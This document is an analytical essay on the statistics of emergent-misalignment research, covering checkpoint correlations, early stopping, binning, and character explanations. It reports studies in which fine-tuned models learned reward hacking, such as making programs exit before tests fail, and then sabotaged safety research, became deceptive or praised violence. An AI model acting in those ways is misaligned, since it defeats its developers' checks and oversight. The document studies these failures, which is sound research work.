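Each new seed requires another training run, but a single run can supply dozens of checkpoints with little extra compute. Correlating two behaviours across those checkpoints can mislead, because two quantities measured over time can correlate strongly even when neither affects the other. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) plots the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England against the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Nobody thinks church weddings cause deaths, but the correlation was 0.95, and by the usual test the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one.

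Both series fell for most of the period. The usual test assumes that each year's value is unrelated to the previous year's, which wasn't true here. Yule used two smooth waves that are uncorrelated over a full cycle to show how badly the test can fail. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the most common correlations are close to 1 or −1, the values furthest from the true correlation of zero. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that for some drifting series, the correlation doesn't settle on a fixed value even when the series are independent.

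Here is a small invented example with five checkpoints of one training run.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a security flaw (%) | 10 | 22 | 34 | 42 | 50 |
| Misaligned answers (%) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.98 because both measures rise. The standard remedy is to correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next. The first measure rises by 12, 12, 8 and 8 points and the second by 3, 1, 3 and 1. The correlation between these changes is exactly zero, so misalignment did not rise faster when the model was learning faster.

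Repeating the analysis with a new seed doesn't solve the problem, because the new run is likely to drift in the same way. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the 18 models trained for the paper, word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more between models at the same step, from step 80 onwards, across seeds and three architectures. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, a nonsense correlation will replicate across seeds.

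Correlating changes between checkpoints can miss a real link because each change contains the noise of two scores. For example, misalignment might rise by 1 point when each score is accurate only to within 3 points. The method can also miss an effect that takes several checkpoints to appear.

### When the misbehaviour appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint about every five steps in training runs of about 40 steps. For the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, they identified the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly in alignment. By then, the models had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill on average. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill with one seed and all of it with the other, and its alignment then fell sharply. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant difference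 was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early avoids it. At least for code, models do seem to learn the skill before they become misaligned. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that models are equally aligned, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes favours one that passed by luck. Stopping early may also leave some misalignment in place. Under prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its secure control, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, too early for any stopping point to keep 90% of the skill without the misalignment.

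The correlations over checkpoints need the caution that Yule advised. In one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, coding security and truthfulness on a standard test had a correlation of 0.89, and the researchers suggest that the model was learning something general, such as being deceptive. But two measures that both fall during training would give a similar figure without any such link. The average correlation between coding skill and general misalignment was only 0.07, but this doesn't show that they are unrelated. If the model finishes learning the skill by step 8 and only then starts to become misaligned, the correlation will be low even if the skill led to the misalignment.

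Changing the training gives better evidence. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders the intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein retrained it with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 3% of the default. The retrained model kept 98% of the coding skill and lost about three quarters of the misalignment. One training run per setting is weak evidence, but the gap is large, and drift can't explain it.

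### An effect of answer length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) kept behaviour from drifting in only one direction by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Only 40 safe examples were needed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This seemed to reveal something about how models retain good behaviour.

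Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so switching datasets had changed the length of the answers as well as their safety. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Deliberately changing the training protects against drift, but not against other differences between the datasets.

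The back-and-forth design did expose a false signal of misalignment. Earlier researchers had reported that the weights added in fine-tuning change direction sharply around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn at around step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases. In an ordinary training run, which has only one phase, the turn would have looked like a good indicator of misalignment.

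### Reward hacking and a test of the link

A model can learn bad behavior even when nobody writes bad examples for it. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, can teach a model reward hacking, such as making a program exit before the tests can fail it. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack this way also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

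In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. As expected, hacking and misalignment rose together across checkpoints, but any two quantities that increase during training would do so. To test the link, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models during training that hacking was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny got the same result, and their inoculated models scored about as well as models that never learned to hack. They also trained models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed, and those models did not become more misaligned.

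These experiments show much more than the two rising curves do. Closing the loopholes removes both the hacking and the misalignment, so training time alone doesn't cause the misalignment. Inoculation removes most of the misalignment but keeps the hacking, so hacking doesn't always lead to misalignment. What the model learns from hacking seems to depend on whether the prompt presents it as cheating.

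The result is not yet well established across models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with other open models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models hacked consistently, but misalignment did not appear reliably across models or runs. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation, but the models had little misalignment for it to reduce. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide error bars make this finding hard to interpret.

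Jose and Stastny also tried to train the reassuring message into the model, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described hacking as useful to developers. Its answers endorsed hacking, even under hostile questioning, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. They treated each training run as one observation. The four runs with documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than the five without, which scored from 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, and extra transcripts from the same runs could not make it smaller. This p-value is less impressive than many in the field, but it is much better evidence about a training method.

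### Distance from the training data

Even a thoroughly misaligned model misbehaves on some prompts and not on others. GPT-4o trained on insecure code scored 32 percentage points lower on alignment than the version trained on secure code when Schreiber and Goldstein asked for its wish, but only 2 points lower when a user complained about her husband. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these differences between prompts before the harmful training begins. They ran prompts through the original model and measured how far its internal activity on each prompt was from its average on the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

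*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to prompts that were further from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. It was −0.07 in the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning. The paper also reports that a model's internal activity on a prompt before fine-tuning predicts its alignment score on that prompt afterwards.

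But Li and colleagues calculated the −0.73 correlation by sorting 822 prompts by distance, dividing them into bins of up to 20 and correlating the bin averages rather than the values for individual prompts. An example with 12 invented prompts shows the effect of binning.

| Distance | Scores for evil | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 60, 0, 60, 0 | 30 |
| Middle | 50, 0, 30, 0 | 20 |
| Far | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

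Over the three averages the correlation is −1. Over the 12 prompts it is −0.33. Averaging removes most of what makes one prompt different from its neighbours and keeps the trend, just as Robinson's correlation for race grew when he moved from persons to states. If the trend is a straight line and the rest is independent noise, a correlation of $r$ over single prompts becomes roughly

$$r_{\text{bin}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/k}}$$

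over bins of $k$ prompts. With bins of 20, a value of −0.73 corresponds to about −0.23 for single prompts, which would explain about 5% of the variance.

Binning doesn't create a trend where none exists, as the near-zero figure for the original models shows. It is also a reasonable way to find which broad regions of prompts are risky, but it gives a misleading impression of how well distance predicts the answer to a particular prompt. Some of the scatter that binning removes is error by the judge, whose scores correlated at only 0.60 with human ones. Averaging neighbouring prompts also removes real differences between them, so the better way to remove the judge's error is to collect and score several answers to the same prompt.

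Distance may partly reflect how much room a prompt leaves for an evil answer. For the three datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and a request for advice leaves far more room for evil than a request for a translation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate prompts for how much room they leave, and prompts with more room produced more misalignment. This room can't fully explain the effect of distance, because for insecure code Li and colleagues found no strong relation between distance and open-endedness. Askin and colleagues also trained a small model on artificial data in which every prompt has exactly one aligned and one misaligned answer. Misalignment still spread more to similar tasks than to dissimilar ones, and similarity of task mattered more than similarity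 of topic.

Distance helps to predict which questions are dangerous, but it is nearly useless for predicting which wording of a question is. Li and colleagues made about 200 versions of each of eight questions by adding random words or word fragments to the end. The scores for evil varied widely between versions of the same question, but their average correlation with distance was only between −0.06 and −0.12 in the three models tested, even after binning. For paraphrases, the average correlations were −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07.

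### One character or several behaviours

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it praise violence. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes something general that affects everything the model does. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, call this a character and describe it as a latent control variable, a hidden setting that governs behaviour across tasks. They trained two models on answers that an "evil" assistant might give to questions about health, careers or cars. These models became much more misaligned than models trained on merely incorrect advice. They also gave evil answers on other topics, but kept their general knowledge.

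This is good evidence that a disposition can spread across topics, but weaker evidence that a single variable underlies different behaviours. The training examples showed evil intent directly, so a model that gives evil answers on a new topic is repeating the behaviour it was trained on. Su and colleagues also trained sycophantic and fabricating characters and found that each expressed its own trait. They do not claim that character explains all misalignment.

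Alternatively, fine-tuning may change several behaviours separately, by amounts that depend on the examples. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, a single misalignment rate based on Betley's eight questions explains about 60% of the variation in the profiles of eight behaviours, which is consistent with either view. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

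The shared 60% could arise without any common character, because strong training could raise all eight behaviours separately, much as a developer's overall effort can produce a general alignment factor across models. The differences within pairs could be partly due to chance. Domingues and colleagues compared them with the variation from resampling questions, about 0.07, but they trained each combination with only one seed, so they can't say how much two runs of the same combination would differ. Retraining a few of the 104 combinations with five seeds each would show whether a profile depends on the dataset or the seed.

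Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that general misalignment and loss of truthfulness are separate behaviours. Of 23 combinations of model and seed, seven showed general misalignment, 13 showed a loss of truthfulness, and only five showed both. Chance alone would give an overlap of about four. Knowing that a model had become less truthful would therefore have been almost no help in predicting whether it had also become more violent or power-seeking.

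Li and colleagues argue against a general evil persona. When they prompted four models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the models differed widely under the evil prompt, with a correlation of +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's was as strong as after fine-tuning. A general evil persona could also still show more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

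Their experiments on the model's internal activity are harder to reconcile with a single character. Other researchers had found that different harmful datasets shift a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. In Olmo, Li and colleagues confirmed this for bad medical and bad financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. They then took the model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, and removed a direction from its activity as it wrote. Removing the medical-advice direction cut the rate to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled it, to 15.3%, so removing that direction is not a general cure for misalignment.
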